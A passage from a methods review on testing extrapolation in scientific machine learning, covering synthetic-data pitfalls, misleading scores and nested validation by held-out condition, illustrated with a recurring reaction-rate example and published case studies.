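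The copied profile beats the adapted LSTM at all three points and the adapted PINN at two. At 0.012 its R² is 0.986, against 0.985 for the LSTM. The temperatures barely change over such short distances, so a high R² there is weak evidence that a model has learned how heat spreads. At a Fourier number of 0.05 the copied profile's R² would be about 0.5, so a test there would be much more informative.

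Anyone who reuses the benchmark should also check the printed series for the exact solution. Its coefficients should be 2(−1)ⁿ/(nπ). As printed, the series gives a scaled temperature of x − 1 instead of 0 at the start of the process. Checking a generator at a limit where the answer is obvious catches this kind of mistake.

The more basic difficulty is that the study uses the exact solution to guide the extrapolation. The LSTM makes a prediction at the next Fourier number outside its range, and the researchers compare it with the exact solution. If the prediction is accurate enough, they add it to the data the LSTM uses for its next prediction. The introduction also describes adjusting fitting coefficients and correction factors at each step until the prediction agrees with the exact solution. If they did this, the exact values outside the range became training data, and each test went only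 one small step beyond known answers. A later part of the paper says the exact solution was used only for scoring. That would be closer to real extrapolation, since the LSTM would have to build on its own earlier predictions. But the acceptance check would still stop a run that went wrong, and such a check is impossible when the later temperatures are unknown.

The PINN is trained to satisfy the heat equation at Fourier numbers below 0.001 and to match the starting temperature, and its design fixes the temperatures at both ends. These conditions determine the temperature everywhere without any measurements, so the PINN is solving a known equation and doesn't have to extrapolate from data. This is a good method when the equation is known, but the PINN's score does not indicate how a model would do on a process without a known equation.

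With a small change, the researchers could use the exact solution for both tuning and testing. They could tune the models against it up to 0.012, then freeze every setting, run the models to 0.05 without any checks, and score the whole run afterwards. Some users of LSR-Synth already separate tuning from testing in this way. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), the search program receives only the problem description and the 4,000 training samples, and the data outside the training range are not used to choose a formula.

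## How success on synthetic data can mislead

A synthetic test shows how a model performs on the law, inputs and noise that the test's designer chose. If one of these choices differs from the real experiment in a way that matters, a model can pass the test and fail in use. Mistakes are easy to make because convenient choices, such as evenly spread inputs and independent noise, also tend to make models look good.

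### A generator that shares a model's formula

The chemist's artificial experiments were all generated from Arrhenius' law. The straight line in 1/T is the same law with fitted constants, so its typical error at 400 K was only 0.048 in ln k. This test measures how noise affects the constants, but it cannot show whether the real reaction follows the law.

Suppose that the reactants must first reach the surface of a catalyst, and that they arrive at a rate that does not depend on temperature. The time to arrive and the time to react add up, so the overall rate constant k is given by

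1/k = 1/k_chem + 1/k_limit.

k_chem follows Arrhenius' law as before, and k_limit is 200 times the rate at 300 K. The limit slows the reaction by 0.5% at 300 K, 8% at 350 K and 43% at 400 K.

If the chemist fits the line in 1/T to data from this reaction, the fit accounts for most of the slowing by lowering the activation energy from 50 to 48.7 kJ/mol. Between 300 and 350 K, the line differs from the true curve by only about 0.01 in ln k, a tenth of the noise, but at 400 K it predicts a rate about 1.5 times too high.

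The chemist's other checks would miss this too. The expected random cross-validation RMSE is 0.102 with or without the limit. When 350 K is held out, the line's systematic error there is 0.03, about two-thirds of a standard error. Cross-validation would need about 3,700 measurements at the six temperatures to distinguish the line from the true law at three standard errors. If the limit were 50 times the 300 K rate, the line would be 2.5 times too high at 400 K, but the chemist might notice because the error at a held-out 350 K would be 2.2 standard errors.

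The line in 1/T would have passed a synthetic benchmark built from the single law, and that benchmark would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

| Model | Typical error in ln k at 400 K, single law | Typical error with the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in 1/T | 0.048 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic in T | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Straight line in T | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Table of condition means | 2.1 | 1.7 |

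The quadratic performs best under the second law partly by luck. It predicts that the rate starts to fall above about 460 K, where the real rate levels off.

To avoid this, researchers can generate synthetic data from several laws, including at least one that no candidate model can reproduce. Alternatives to the simple law should come from knowledge of the process, and the useful ones fit the real measurements about as well as the simple law does. If a model's error at 400 K changes ninefold between two such laws, its prediction depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against the measurements.

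Researchers who infer hidden structure from measurements, for example in medical imaging, use the term "inverse crime" for using the same, or nearly the same, theory to create synthetic data and to interpret them (Wirgin, 2018). Wirgin's paper, *The inverse crime*, also questions whether one must always avoid it. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the body with electrical currents, describes a noise-free test on data from the model's own equations as a natural first step, because failing it points to a fault in the program. After that, the guide recommends generating the test data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer grid.

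Changing only the numerical method used to simulate the test data is a weak check on a model trained on synthetic data. *AdjointFlow* (2026), an imaging method, was trained on seismic data simulated with a fourth-order scheme, and switching to second-order test data had a negligible effect on its results. Both schemes approximate the same equation, so this tests sensitivity to numerical error but not whether the equation describes the ground.

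A benchmark can also favour a method because the method's inventor designed the data around it. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (Fall, 2026) proposes a way to choose among the formulas that a search program finds, preferring those whose slope and curvature match the data at the edge of the training range. Fall built 20 test problems in which formulas that fit almost equally well extrapolate very differently. The method beat PySR's default choice on 15 of them, and the share of runs with an R² above 0.5 outside the training range rose from 14% to 34%.

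On 20 equations from SRBench, the share was 60% for both methods, and the new one did better on seven equations and worse on ten. The problem it was designed to fix was more common there, affecting 49 of 100 runs compared with 22 on Fall's own data. Fall attributes this to the slope and curvature at the edge, which distinguish the formulas less well on those equations. Fall reports this result as openly as the favourable one, and others who propose new methods should run the same kind of outside check.

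### Drawing many laws from a grammar

*SYNTHICS* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) avoids depending on a single law by generating hundreds of them from a grammar learned from the 100 Feynman lecture equations. The grammar treats each equation as a tree of operations and records how often each operation contains each combination of others, for example how often a product contains a square root. New equations are generated by sampling at random with these frequencies. Because 100 equations is a small sample, Vepsäläinen adds a constant α to every count, so that combinations rare or absent in the collection can still occur.

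The method then looks for valid inputs to each new equation. It evaluates the equation at 1,000 random points, discards those with infinite or extreme outputs, and derives simple rules from the rest. For the relativistic Doppler formula, it automatically derived the rule that the speed must stay below 0.94 times the speed of light.

Vepsäläinen compared 1,000 generated equations with the original 100 on eight structural features, such as the depth of the tree and the number of variables. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The generated equations passed all eight tests, while a version without the added constant passed two. Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, and with 100 original equations, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points still passes. Vepsäläinen had also chosen the value of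 α that did best on these same tests. The features describe how equations are written, so they are a poor guide to how strongly the resulting curves bend.

In the practical test, Vepsäläinen tuned a boosted-tree model by choosing among 20 combinations of tree depth and learning rate. In each of five repetitions, he learned the grammar from 80 equations, picked the best setting on 80 generated datasets, and checked that setting on the other 20 equations.

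| Data used for choosing the setting | Average rank of the chosen setting, out of 20 | Loss in R² compared with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 test equations themselves | 6.4 | 0.008 |
| Equations from the grammar | 6.0 | 0.007 |
| Random expressions | 9.9 | 0.009 |
| Pure noise | 19.2 | 0.160 |

The grammar clearly beats random expressions in rank, but the difference in R² is only 0.002, which nobody would notice in use. Vepsäläinen points out that many of the top-ranked settings perform almost equally well. The setting chosen with the grammar even ranked slightly better than the one chosen on the test equations themselves, which suggests that differences this small are mostly chance.

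When most settings score about the same, a benchmark can show that a tuning method avoids the bad ones, since choosing on pure noise worsened the result by 0.16. But it cannot show that realistic equations are worth the extra effort, because almost any equations would have led to an acceptable choice. Testing that would require a more consequential choice, such as whether to use a tree or a physical formula at 400 K.

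The "real data" in this experiment were also computed from equations. The 20 test equations came from the same lectures as the 80 that shaped the grammar, and Vepsäläinen computed their tables with the same sampling procedure. The experiment therefore shows that one part of the Feynman collection resembles another, but it does not show whether the chosen settings suit laboratory measurements.

### Evenly spread inputs

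Synthetic inputs often fill their ranges evenly, whereas experimenters tend to change several settings together. Suppose a chemist has 50 measurements in which temperature and pressure rose together, with a correlation of 0.95. A linear model of the correct form is fitted to them and used to predict at a high temperature and a low pressure, each 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. The prediction error from estimating the coefficients is then 1.35 times the noise. With 50 synthetic rows in which temperature and pressure are independent, it is 0.33 times the noise.

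Vepsäläinen tries to make the inputs more realistic by sampling from a random part of each variable's range and clustering some variables around a central value. But the method draws each variable separately and rejects only impossible combinations, so the variables seldom vary together as they do in a laboratory.

The simplest remedy is to keep the inputs in the real table and replace only the measured outputs with values calculated from the law. If the error is much larger than with evenly spread inputs, the experimental design is limiting the prediction, and a few measurements at unusual combinations of inputs would help.

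### Errors that a whole batch shares

Synthetic data generators usually draw a separate random error for each row, but real replicates can share a calibration error. Suppose again that the chemist measures each temperature on a different day, and that the daily shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 in ln k, equal to that of the noise. The table gives the typical error of the line in 1/T at 400 K when the single law is correct.

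| Measurements per temperature | Independent noise only | With a shared shift for each day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Adding replicates appears to solve the problem when the synthetic data has only independent noise. If replicates share a shift, adding more barely helps, and the chemist should measure on more days or at more temperatures instead. The size of the shift has to come from real data, for example from repeating one temperature on several days.

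*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on reconstructing asteroid shapes from telescope data, extends the idea of the inverse crime to noise. It recommends including errors in synthetic data that are not normally distributed, and notes that systematic errors dominate random ones in that field.

### Variables that nobody recorded

A synthetic table normally lists every variable in the law. Real tables leave some out, as the drug-release data probably did. Suppose the chemist ran the experiments from the coolest temperature to the hottest, and the catalyst lost about 5% of its activity between one temperature and the next. The line in 1/T would still fit the data to within 0.004 in ln k, but it would predict a k 35% too low for a reactor with fresh catalyst at 400 K. A synthetic test that varies only temperature could not produce this error.

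Simulators can also leave out variation that affects real experiments. In *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) built a benchmark that calculates how 3D-printed polymer lattices crumple on impact. The same geometry and polymer always give the same result. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the polymers' properties to any particular filament batch, printer or build orientation, all of which affect real parts.

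A scientist can test for this weakness by including a hidden variable in the law and deleting its column before training. The hidden variable should change from batch to batch, and the test should use new batches. If it is independent of the recorded inputs and causes half of the variation in the output, no model can have an expected R² above 0.5 on the new batches. The remedy for drift over time is to measure the temperatures in random order.

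### Test points among the training points

Many synthetic tests split the generated rows at random. Vepsäläinen drew 300 points per equation and used 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the tuning experiment measured only interpolation. Other tests use "extrapolation" for an easier task than the one a chemist faces. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) classed the 10% of samples in the sparsest parts of a dataset as extrapolation points. They found that models with good scores in the dense parts almost always did well on these points too, and suggested choosing models by their interpolation scores.

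That advice may be sound for thinly covered parts of a dataset, but it fails further from the training data. In the tests that shifted the whole input range, the program that did best within the training range fell far behind PySR.

*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a collection of industrial simulations such as metal forming and fluid flow, tests models in a region of simulation settings that does not overlap the one they trained in. The two regions can still be adjacent, so the distance between them needs reporting as well.

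### A score that hides the costly error

Errors that give the same RMSE of ln k can have very different consequences. If the chemist's rate constant is 1.5 times too high, the reactor will be a third too small for its task, but if the constant is 1.5 times too low, the reactor will be larger than necessary and still work.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *TabularMath* that a model can achieve a good R² without learning the underlying rule. They turned 114 mathematical word problems, 100 from a set of school problems and 14 from a competition, into small programs that each produced 2,048 rows of inputs and noise-free answers. In the main experiment, a model trained on 102 rows and then predicted the answers in the 26 rows where they were largest. A prediction counted as correct if it was right after rounding to the nearest whole number. The table covers the school problems.

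| Method | Median R² on the largest answers | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 0.94 | 38.0% |
| PySR | 1.00 | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a language model shown the rows | −1.25 | 39.2% |

TabPFN had the best R² of the nine standard tabular methods and was the only one with a positive median. Yet it gave no correct answers in 70 of the 100 problems. Increasing the number of rows from 128 to 2,048 raised its accuracy on random splits from 39.5% to 62.0%, but its accuracy on the largest answers rose only from 7.8% to 8.2%. The language model had a worse R² than TabPFN but five times as many correct answers, because it tended to get a problem either entirely right or badly wrong.

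Cheng and colleagues explain the gap using the example of a model whose predictions are all too high by one. None of the predictions is correct, but the model's R² is 1 − 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the true answers. If σ is 20, R² is 0.9975.

PySR succeeded partly because its search could use addition, multiplication, division and rounding down, much like the programs that produced the answers. It also received only the main columns, while the tabular methods had between 18 and 98 columns, many of them computed. On the competition problems, it answered only 15.7% correctly. The split is also a milder test of extrapolation than it sounds, because in 82% of the test rows for the school problems, every main input was within its training range.

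Exact answers are the right standard for a tax or pricing rule. For a rate constant, that standard is far too strict, and the share of predictions within a set tolerance, say 10%, is more useful. In either case, before the test, the person who will use the predictions has to say how large an error they can accept.

Cieślak and Czyżewski scored the designs chosen using their models. In their lattice benchmark, the goal is to find the lightest design that survives a 6 kg weight dropped from half a metre. A design is feasible if the peak force stays below 3,500 N and the lattice crushes by at least 40 mm. For each of five polymers, they trained three neural networks to predict the force during crushing. The first was trained only on the data, the second was also trained to match the absorbed energy, and the third had further physical penalties. From 25,000 candidates, they took the ten lightest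 designs that each network predicted to be feasible.

| Polymer | Network | Curve error | Feasible designs among the ten | Extra mass of the best one, grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETG | Energy | 0.405 | 10 | 5.9 |
| PETG | All penalties | 0.408 | 7 | 5.9 |
| PETG | Data only | 0.408 | 0 | None found |
| PLA | Energy | 0.119 | 2 | 5.0 |
| PLA | Data only | 0.462 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Carbon-fibre nylon | Data only | 0.260 | 2 | 0.0 |
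| Carbon-fibre nylon | Energy | 0.402 | 10 | 6.9 |

The curve error is the RMSE of the force divided by the range of forces. The last column compares the lightest feasible design among the ten with the lightest in the whole pool. For PETG, three networks with almost the same curve error found ten, seven and zero feasible designs. For TPU, a flexible polymer, the network with the lowest curve error found no feasible designs, although 65% of the candidates were feasible.

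A likely reason is that the curve error averages over all designs and the whole crush, while the engineer's choice depends on the peak force of a few designs near the limit. Searching for the lightest design also favours designs whose peak force the network underestimates.

The two decision scores can also disagree. For carbon-fibre nylon, the data-only network found the lightest feasible design in the pool, but eight of its ten suggestions were infeasible. It would suit an engineer who can build and test all ten but would be dangerous for one who builds only the first. Most of these results come from a single training run per network, and Cieślak and Czyżewski treat them as evidence that the scores disagree, not as a ranking of the networks.

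### Whether general benchmarks should include physical laws

General benchmarks for tabular models mostly exclude data computed from a formula. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) removed tables whose target is a deterministic function of the inputs, mainly from games such as poker and chess. It argued that these tables differ greatly from most real tables and "should be studied separately". *TabArena* (2025) excludes artificial data generated from deterministic functions or simulated distributions. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark for choosing input columns, warns that synthetic data may distort the interpretation of results.

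The most detailed case is in *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena. The benchmark is meant to show how models perform in practice, so each table must come from a real application in which someone would choose a tabular model. No one needs a tabular model when the formula is already known. The paper accepts that simulated data, such as particle physics data, can represent real distributions, but leaves them to specialised benchmarks.

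Synthetic datasets can also unbalance a benchmark. According to Tenachi and colleagues, the Feynman tables made up about 11% of the datasets considered for TabArena. Including them all would have given one textbook more influence on the overall ranking than most real applications. The final suite of 51 datasets contains none of them.

Filtering benchmark tables by difficulty can unintentionally exclude some physical laws. *OmniTabBench* (2026) keeps only tables on which at least one of four models scores between 0.1 and 0.9. This removes a smooth law with little noise if all four models reach an R² above 0.9 on it.

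Tenachi and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks for tabular models have a blind spot. Measurements of physical processes are a major use of tables, yet these benchmarks contain no physical laws, and no current tabular foundation model has trained on a physical law with units. The benchmarks therefore don't reveal that the models' uncertainty intervals are too wide on noise-free data. Their rankings may also not hold for physical equations. In BeyondArena, tuning let conventional models overtake the foundation models on some kinds of data, but on the 316 physical equations it did not.

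This reply is a convincing reason to test physical laws somewhere, but it doesn't require mixing them into a general average. Studying them in a separate benchmark, as the 2022 paper suggested, would satisfy both sides if someone maintained it and model developers reported their results on it. *ScoringBench* (2026) takes a middle course by admitting computed tables only if they already belong to established collections and add variety.

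Measurements of processes with a known law avoid much of the dispute, because they contain real errors but can be checked against that law. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists two such datasets alongside its synthetic ones, one with six rows from Kepler's work of 1619 and one with 26 from a 1912 study of variable stars. Kepler's data stop at Saturn, so a formula fitted to them can be tested on Uranus and Neptune, which are about two and three times as far from the Sun.

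## Choosing and tuning a model for use outside the data

Scientists use validation splits both to score a model and to select its type and settings, such as the depth of a tree or the degree of a polynomial. If a scientist selects on random folds and then scores on held-out conditions, the score is valid but the chosen model may extrapolate poorly. In the chemist's random cross-validation, the table of condition means scored better than the straight line in T, so a later test at 350 K would only show that the chemist had selected the worse model.

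Random folds reveal little about how much flexibility can increase error outside the data, as the choice of a polynomial's degree shows. The third column gives the expected RMSE at 350 K for polynomials fitted to the other five temperatures.

| Polynomial in T | Random cross-validation RMSE, in ln k | RMSE at a held-out 350 K | Typical error at 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0.111 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
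| Degree 2 | 0.103 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Degree 3 | 0.104 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Degree 4 | 0.105 | 0.51 | 9.8 |

Between degrees two and four, the random cross-validation score worsens by less than 2%, while the error at 400 K grows 30-fold. The held-out scores rank the four polynomials in the same order as their errors at 400 K. These results are averages over many datasets. In a single dataset, the cubic would beat the quadratic at 350 K about a quarter of the time, because the test covers only one condition. Random cross-validation tests on all 60 measurements and would rank the cubic above the quadratic only about 15% of the time. However, it doesn't show how much this mistake increases the error outside the data, and it favors the more flexible model whenever flexibility improves predictions even slightly within the data.

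### Selecting at the edge of the data

*Beyond Limits* (Garcia and Naets, 2025) proposes a selection rule called leave-boundary-out. The engineer holds out the samples at the boundary of the training data for validation, trains the candidate models on the interior, and keeps the settings that predict the boundary best. The rule works because settings that hardly affect the error inside the data affect it strongly outside, as in the polynomial example.

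Garcia and Naets tested the rule on synthetic problems and on four real problems from mechanical, process and materials engineering. It consistently improved extrapolation compared with a typical data split and usually selected simpler models. It also narrowed the gap between models that search for a trend and models with a radial basis function (squared-exponential) kernel, probably because validation at the boundary favours longer length scales.

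The selected models were worse at interpolation, so someone who needs both interpolation and extrapolation may want two models. On a small grid, most conditions lie on the boundary, so holding out only one end of the range is more practical than holding out the whole boundary.

*A Bayesian Framework for Extrapolative Emulation of Spatially Gridded Simulation Data* (2026) uses a one-sided version to tune a model that predicts simulation output at finer resolutions than those already run. Its "hold-next-out" rule withholds the finest available resolution, fits the model to the coarser ones with every combination of two penalty strengths, and compares the squared errors on the withheld run. Among combinations with errors within 0.1% of the lowest, it selects the one whose two penalties are closest to equal.

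*Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a much larger dataset, with 7,546 measurements from 18 tokamaks. These fusion machines confine hot plasma with magnetic fields, and their designers need to predict how long the plasma keeps its energy. The paper's hybrid model combines a power law, fitted first and then frozen, with a neural network trained on the law's errors. The network is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a separate curve for each connection.

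A penalty limits the size of the network's correction. To set its strength, the team took the top 10% of the training data in the variable they wanted to extrapolate, which they call the inner edge, and fitted the candidates to the rest. They then chose the strength with the lowest value of

E_val + 0.5 E_edge + max(0, E_edge − E_law),

where E_val is the hybrid's RMSE on random validation samples, E_edge is its RMSE on the inner edge, and E_law is the power law's RMSE there. The last term penalises a correction that makes the law worse near the edge. The team refitted the chosen hybrid to all the training data before predicting the held-out measurements. The table gives the average R² over ten complete repetitions.

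| Test data | Power law | KAN alone | Power law with KAN correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Magnetic field above 4 tesla | 0.78 | −7.7 | 0.44 |
| Plasma radius above 3 metres | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Unusual combinations of five main variables | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The network alone scored best on random splits and worst in two of the three held-out tests. The hybrid was nearly as accurate inside the data and far more stable outside it.

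Selection at the inner edge penalised corrections that made the power law worse, but the hybrid's correction still did so at high magnetic fields. Of the 86 measurements in that test, 82 came from one machine with no data in the training set, so an inner edge made up of other machines could not show how the correction would behave on that machine. The study also did not compare this hybrid with one tuned on random folds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the selection rule and how much from the power law.

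### Nested validation by condition

The selected model's score usually underestimates its error, whichever split is used for selection. If ten candidates are equally accurate and their estimated errors vary independently with standard deviation s, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5s below the true error on average, and the lowest of a hundred about 2.5s below. With eight held-out conditions, s is about 25% of the RMSE, so the lowest of ten estimates would be almost 40% below the true error. Real candidates tend to fail on the same samples, which makes the effect smaller.

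Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this optimism on random data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample as inputs, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They tuned two types of classifier on each dataset, choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validation error. That error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type and in 38% for the other.

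Tuning can also make a model worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to minimise its four-fold cross-validation error. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the sample.

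Nested cross-validation removes the optimism from the score by repeating the entire selection inside each training set. For extrapolation, both loops should hold out whole conditions:

1. Hold out one condition for the final test.
2. Hold out each of the remaining conditions in turn, fit every candidate to the others, and record its error.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest average error and refit it to everything except the condition from step 1.
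4. Predict the condition from step 1 and record the error.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until every condition has been the final test.
6. Apply steps 2 and 3 to the complete dataset to get the model for actual use.

With six temperatures, the chemist needs 30 fits per candidate for step 2 and six refits for step 3. If the reactor will run hotter than any measurement, only held-out tests at the top of the range are relevant. The chemist would train the candidates on 300 to 330 K, choose the one with the lowest error at 340 K, refit it to 300 to 340 K, and test it at 350 K.

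Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation gave an error close to that on independent data. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* later confirmed this for a range of sample sizes, again using pure noise. Both studies tested classifiers with ordinary random folds. The same reasoning applies to held-out conditions because it requires only that the final test play no part in the selection.

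The outer score evaluates the whole selection procedure, since different outer folds may select different models. If they do, the data don't determine the choice, and the scientist should be suspicious of whichever model wins on the full dataset. Nesting also doesn't prevent the overfitting that Cawley and Talbot found. They argue that low variance in a selection score is as important as lack of bias, and scores from a handful of conditions have high variance. A scientist who selects this way should therefore compare a few well-motivated candidates rather than search through hundreds of settings.

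### Seven batches in a crystalliser

In *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026) applied nested validation to seven batches from a pilot plant that evaporates water from a citric acid solution under vacuum until crystals form. Operators adjust the steam and vacuum throughout to prevent foaming, so no two batches follow the same course.

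The physical model predicts the mass and temperature of the solution over time. In it, evaporation is proportional to the difference between the water's vapour pressure and the pressure in the vessel, and heating is proportional to the difference between the steam's temperature and the solution's. The team compared this model with several hybrids. One multiplies the physical terms by linear functions of temperature and water content, another multiplies them by the output of a neural network, and a third replaces them entirely with a network. A "feature learning" version fits polynomials inside the physical formulas.

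In each outer fold, the researchers held out one batch and used the other six to train and tune the networks. The loss combined the errors in temperature and mass.

| Model | Training loss, × 10⁻² | Loss on held-out batches, × 10⁻² | Standard deviation across batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| With linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| With neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
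| Feature learning | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |
| Neural network terms | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |

The pure network terms had the lowest training loss, but the linear correction had the lowest loss on held-out batches. The linear correction clearly did better than the physical model. Its advantage over the neural correction is not clear, because their average losses differ by 0.39 and the neural correction's average over seven batches has a standard error of about 0.7. Consistency is a better reason to choose the linear correction, since the neural models did well on some batches and badly on others.

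Villumsen and colleagues also compared the model types by their outer scores, so choosing the linear correction on this evidence probably makes 1.88 slightly optimistic. A fully nested procedure would also choose the model type in the inner loop. The team describes such a step but reports scores separately for each type.

The gain was smaller for the time at which crystals appear, which is the quantity operators care about. The linear hybrid predicted it with an RMSE of 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the physical model. One batch crystallised late at a lower temperature, which suggests that the rule for when crystals form, fitted to the other batches, does not hold there, a problem that correcting evaporation or heating would not fix.

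### A winner that fell to seventh place

The waterjet study by Grewe and Frochte shows how unstable model selection can be with about a hundred samples. They removed unreliable measurements from the original 155, set aside 15 points as a test set, and ran ten-fold cross-validation on 96 of the remaining points. The table gives the RMSE in millimetres for three of their models.

| Model | 15-point test set | Ten-fold cross-validation | Ten-fold, after tuning |
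|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian process | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Physical equation with Gaussian process correction | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Boosted trees ranked first on the test set but seventh in cross-validation, where Gaussian processes ranked highest. Errors were several times larger for deep cuts than for shallow ones, so a score from 15 test points depends heavily on which deep cuts are among them.

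The physical equation explains about half the variance in depth, and the hybrid built on it was about as accurate as a Gaussian process alone. Grewe and Frochte give two figures for the plain Gaussian process with the same outlier filter, 0.44 and 0.51, and the hybrid's 0.43 is not significantly better than either. The hybrid's scores varied less from fold to fold, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Using the same equation with boosted trees raised their average percentage error from 38% to 50%, probably because the equation's errors vary smoothly and trees approximate smooth curves with steps.

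Tuning used 60 trials with five inner folds of about 16 points each. It improved the boosted trees considerably but made the hybrid worse, because 16 points are too few to guide a search over the settings of a two-stage model. The plain Gaussian process barely changed, since it already fits its kernel to the training data. The tuned boosted trees matched the untuned hybrid, so the ranking of the two depends on how much each is tuned.

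The folds were random, so none of these scores measures extrapolation. The 19 points that at least one outlier filter had flagged appeared only in training, so the models were never tested on them. These points had the most extreme depths, typically very deep cuts at high pressure and low speed, and are the most relevant to a workshop planning to use 6,000 bar.

### What to try at 20, 100 and 300 samples

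The simplest way to bring physical knowledge into a model is to change the inputs, as the chemist does by using 1/T instead of T. This adds no coefficients and suits any dataset size. The gain depends on the quality of the feature. *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions* (2024) used a formula-searching program to construct new inputs and reported average improvements outside the training distribution of 3.7% for conventional models and 10.2% for neural networks. If a program searches for the feature, the search belongs in the inner loop with the rest of model selection.

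Constraints on shape, such as requiring the output to rise with temperature, also need no extra data. Ramlan and Kronberger summarise earlier work in which such constraints helped formula-searching programs predict outside the data, especially when the data were noisy, though less so for strongly nonlinear problems. A constraint excludes absurd predictions but may leave a wide range of plausible ones. Physical constraints can also help a model extrapolate in one direction but not the other. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* held out each of three steels in turn. Its physics-constrained networks predicted the softest steel well, with one network giving 2.01 to 2.26 GPa against a true hardness of 2.00 GPa. Only ridge regression could extrapolate to the hardest steel, with an error of 12.3%.

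Adding a fitted correction to a physical law is a gamble on whether the law is wrong, and its value depends on the number of samples. Suppose the chemist adds one term to Arrhenius' law, so that

ln k = a − b/T + cT.

The table gives typical errors in ln k at 400 K, with the samples spread equally over the original six temperatures. In the last two columns, the rate at which reactants reach the catalyst limits the reaction, as in the earlier example.

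| Samples | Law alone, law correct | Law with correction, law correct | Law alone, with the limit | Law with correction, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 102 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

With about 20 samples, adding a correction term to a physical law makes the prediction worse even when the law is wrong, because noise in the extra coefficient adds more error than the correction removes. This favours a physical law with two to four constants, or a straight line in the physical variables, with little or no tuning.

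With about 100 samples, adding a one-term correction to a law reduces the error if the law is wrong but increases it if the law is right. It is worth testing the law on held-out conditions without a correction, with the one-term correction, and with a smooth correction such as a Gaussian process.

With 300 samples, the correction does little harm if the law holds, and a more flexible correction becomes a reasonable candidate if there are enough conditions to test it. This example still has only six temperatures, and the corrected law's error would stay at 0.26 however often the chemist repeated the measurements, because the added term has the wrong form.

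These figures apply to one law and one noise level, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere. The waterjet study is the only one here that varied the sample size directly, by training on 20% to 100% of the data. The hybrid's scores were steadier only with the full dataset, although Grewe and Frochte had expected the physical equation to help most when data were scarce. Because the folds were random, this result is little evidence of how much the equation would help at a new pressure.

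### When to stop selecting and measure

When the remaining candidates' held-out scores differ by less than the noise, the choice between them matters only if their predictions at the intended condition differ by more than the application can tolerate. In that case, more tuning will not help. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) makes the related point that where the upper and lower bounds on a function outside the data differ, the data and the assumptions together do not identify its value.

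The scientist then needs a new condition, and the best one is where the surviving models disagree most relative to the uncertainty of the comparison. For two models with predictions f₁(x) and f₂(x), a simple measure is

D(x) = |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| / √(σ²/n + s²(x)),

where σ is the noise in one measurement, n is the number of replicates planned at x, and s(x) is the standard error of the prediction under test. With more than two survivors, the scientist can compute D for each pair and look for a condition that separates them all.

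Suppose the chemist has narrowed the choice to the plain Arrhenius law and the version that limits the rate to 200 times its value at 300 K. The table shows how well ten new measurements at one temperature would distinguish them.

| New temperature | Difference in ln k | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 325 K | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 360 K | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 370 K | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 380 K | 0.19 | 3.8 |
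| 400 K | 0.43 | 7.5 |

Ten measurements at 380 K would separate the two laws better than 3,700 at the original temperatures. A measurement at 325 K would fill the largest gap in the data but would be almost useless for separating them. If the chemist can measure at 400 K, that is the obvious choice, because it also tests the intended use directly.

Shared errors can change this calculation. With the daily calibration shifts from the earlier example, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors at 380 K and 2.3 at 400 K.

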